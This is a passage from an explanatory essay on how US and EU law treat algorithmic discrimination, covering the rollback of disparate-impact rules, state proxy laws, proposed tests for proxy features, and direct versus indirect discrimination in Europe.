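Neither set of allegations, as described here, identifies whether a proxy feature or a bad target caused the rejections or delays. *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, a complaint filed in August 2025, is more specific about inputs, alleging that the broadcaster's hiring software used postcodes, schools and employment history, and disproportionately excluded Black applicants.

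### The federal government abandons disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order argued that such liability pushes businesses to balance their decisions by race to avoid being sued.

Agencies then began to remove disparate impact liability from their regulations. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its provisions for programmes that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

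On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. It now states that the Act does not provide for one. Neutral criteria violate the amended regulation only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording.

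The hypothetical lender's missed-payments model was more accurate than its postcode model and approved more of group B. Under the old regulation, a rejected customer could have pointed to the better model and won at the third step. Under the new regulation, the customer has to prove that the lender used postcodes in order to disadvantage group B. A lender that trains on biased default records is also not liable unless it intended the bias.

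The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statute. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court said that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes a consequence. The credit law forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race but has no phrase describing a consequence. Orrick (2026), a law firm, reports that industry commenters agreed with this reading and welcomed a lighter regulatory burden.

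NCLC replies that courts and agencies under presidents of both parties had accepted the effects test for nearly fifty years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. A Senate report from the 1970s also cites *Griggs* as a model for the credit law. This history is the opponents' best argument. Their claim that *Griggs* interpreted the same words is weaker, because the employment law in that case also mentions practices that "adversely affect" employees.

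The rule has been in force since July 21, 2026. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, had sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in that case run until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the Bureau. A second suit began in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out the plaintiffs' side, including the argument that credit discrimination now takes disguised forms in products that use AI.

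In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then decide, without a test written by the agency, when such claims are possible. The proposal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so people could still bring these claims over homes and mortgages. An agency also cannot repeal the employment provisions that Congress enacted in 1991.

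The practical loss is in enforcement, because a rejected applicant rarely knows what a model predicts or how it scored other people, while a federal agency can demand the records. The government's 2022 case against Meta, which led the company to change how it delivered housing ads, relied partly on disparate impact.

### State laws on postcodes, proxies and automated decisions

State law can fill part of this gap. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may still violate state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May.

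Two states mention proxies by name. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers that use AI in hiring and other employment decisions from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". Employers could still argue about whether this covers a model that uses zip codes to estimate commuting time rather than to guess race, even if both uses lead to the same people being rejected. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. That definition depends on association alone, so the employer's purpose doesn't matter, but it can cover inputs that also predict something useful about the individual.

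Both states' definitions concern a model's inputs. An Illinois employer could delete every postcode from its data and still train its model to predict ratings given by biased supervisors, although the Illinois law also prohibits AI that has a discriminatory effect.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty could have covered a badly chosen target, but the state replaced the law before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty and applies only to automated tools used in "consequential decisions". It also drops annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still meet disclosure and record-keeping rules,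 which only the attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

### Choosing the tool with the least proxy power

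Fagan thinks US law lacks a clear test for proxies and proposes one. Under this test, if two tools predict equally well, an organisation would have to use the one whose inputs have less total proxy power.

In his example, a bank predicts default from two facts about each applicant, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Each explains half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all of the variation, leaving none for the other two. They predicted default only because they revealed who was divorced, and US law protects marital status in lending. If the statistician then finds that military service predicts default just as well and has no connection with marital status, the bank should use military service instead.

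Fagan admits that such a convenient substitute is unlikely, because anything that predicts default as well as marital status does would probably correlate with it. For tools that differ in accuracy, he suggests that lawmakers set caps on proxy power and adjust them as courts learn more. He would leave the search for better tools to claimants, but they would need access to the data for testing. Defendants have little reason to look hard for alternatives to their own models.

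The test gives a sensible result for the hypothetical lender, which must drop postcode because it adds nothing once the model includes missed payments. But the test takes the organisation's goal as given and compares tools by how accurately they predict, so when the target is biased, it favours the tool that best reproduces the bias. In the earlier policing example, the model that included neighbourhood was better at predicting arrests but worse at identifying frequent offenders. Fagan's rule would let the court keep that model unless its proxy power exceeded a cap.

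Reducing a variable's power as a proxy for group membership does not always help that group. When economists refitted the Federal Reserve's credit model to stop account age from standing in for a borrower's age, young people's scores fell.

A more basic objection is that a cap on proxy power would be a political choice expressed as a number, because, as *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues, defining a proxy is a political choice. This is a reason for legislators to set the cap openly, but not to reject Fagan's rule where dropping a proxy doesn't reduce accuracy.

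Swisher proposes measuring a system's decisions instead of its inputs. A system would be presumed discriminatory if the mutual information between its classifications and a protected characteristic passed a set threshold. Claimants would no longer have to identify which input was responsible, but the threshold would have to be very low. The table applies the measure to lenders with equal numbers of customers in two groups, on a scale where 1 means the decision reveals the group exactly.

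| Lender's decisions | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio of approval rates | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode model | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Missed-payments model | 75% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| A lender exactly at the four-fifths line | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.007 |

Under a threshold of 0.1, a lender that approves group B at only 60% of group A's rate would pass. Swisher's measure would also work poorly for the health-cost score, because it compares decisions with race and does not account for how sick the patients were.

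### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. Unlike disparate treatment, it doesn't require intent, and there is almost never a defence. The EU's highest court ruled against the use of sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

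Weerts and colleagues argue that some proxy features fall under the stricter rule on direct discrimination. European courts already treat the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The table shows which criteria the courts have found to meet this test and which they have not.

| Criterion | Characteristic | Inextricably linked? |
|---|---|---|
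| Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| Marriage, where same-sex couples cannot marry | Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Reaching a state pension age of 60 for women and 65 for men (UK court) | Sex | Yes |
| Wearing large, conspicuous signs of belief at work | Religion | It can be |
| Wearing any visible sign of belief at work | Religion | No |
| Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |

The pension case concerned a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay and a woman of 62 did not. UK courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone who loses out must have the protected characteristic, although not everyone with the characteristic has to lose out. The EU court is less strict. It has accepted that a ban on wearing large signs of belief at work can be direct religious discrimination, even though some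 people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues think most of the decisions are consistent with asking whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic.

They propose two tests for software. First, the model must contain an inextricably linked input, or a combination of inputs with the same effect. Second, that input must have significantly influenced the person's worse result. In the census data described earlier, the values "husband" and "wife" would almost certainly pass the first test. Being born in Laos would probably fail it. Everyone in the data who was born there was recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there were only 23 such people, and the EU court has refused to presume that citizens of one country share an ethnic origin.

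On this argument, software that marks down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's did, would probably be direct discrimination in the EU if only women could attend. The company could not then defend it by showing that the graduates performed worse. In the United States, without proof of intent, a claim against the same software would have to rest on disparate impact, and the company could use that defence. The hypothetical lender, however, could try to justify its use of postcodes. A fifth of the people in the second postcode belong to group A, so the link between postcode and group is only statistical.

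Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. Courts have decided these cases largely by intuition and not always consistently. It is also unclear how complicated a combination of inputs they would accept as a proxy. A model that passes both tests could still discriminate directly in some other way.

Targets fit poorly under direct discrimination, because a model uses its inputs to assess a person but uses the target only in training. A badly chosen target is more likely to be indirect discrimination, the category that France's Defender of Rights used for Facebook's delivery of job ads. The employer in Zuiderveen Borgesius's example would have to show that selecting for punctuality was a proportionate way to find good staff. Predicting lateness accurately would not be enough, because the employer must justify the target itself. Employers may still be able to argue that a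 system is justified. Weerts and colleagues, for example, imagine a ride-hailing company that defends an error-prone facial recognition system as the only feasible way to keep passengers safe.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Anyone running these tests needs to know who belongs to which group. EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Sex and age are not on that list, so European companies can check for bias by sex more easily than by ethnicity.

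The EU's AI Act adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

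The exception makes proxy features easier to find, because a developer can test whether the inputs reveal ethnicity. It helps less with a biased target, because the developer also needs a second measure to compare the target with. For a health-cost score, that measure comes from patients' medical records, which are also sensitive data.
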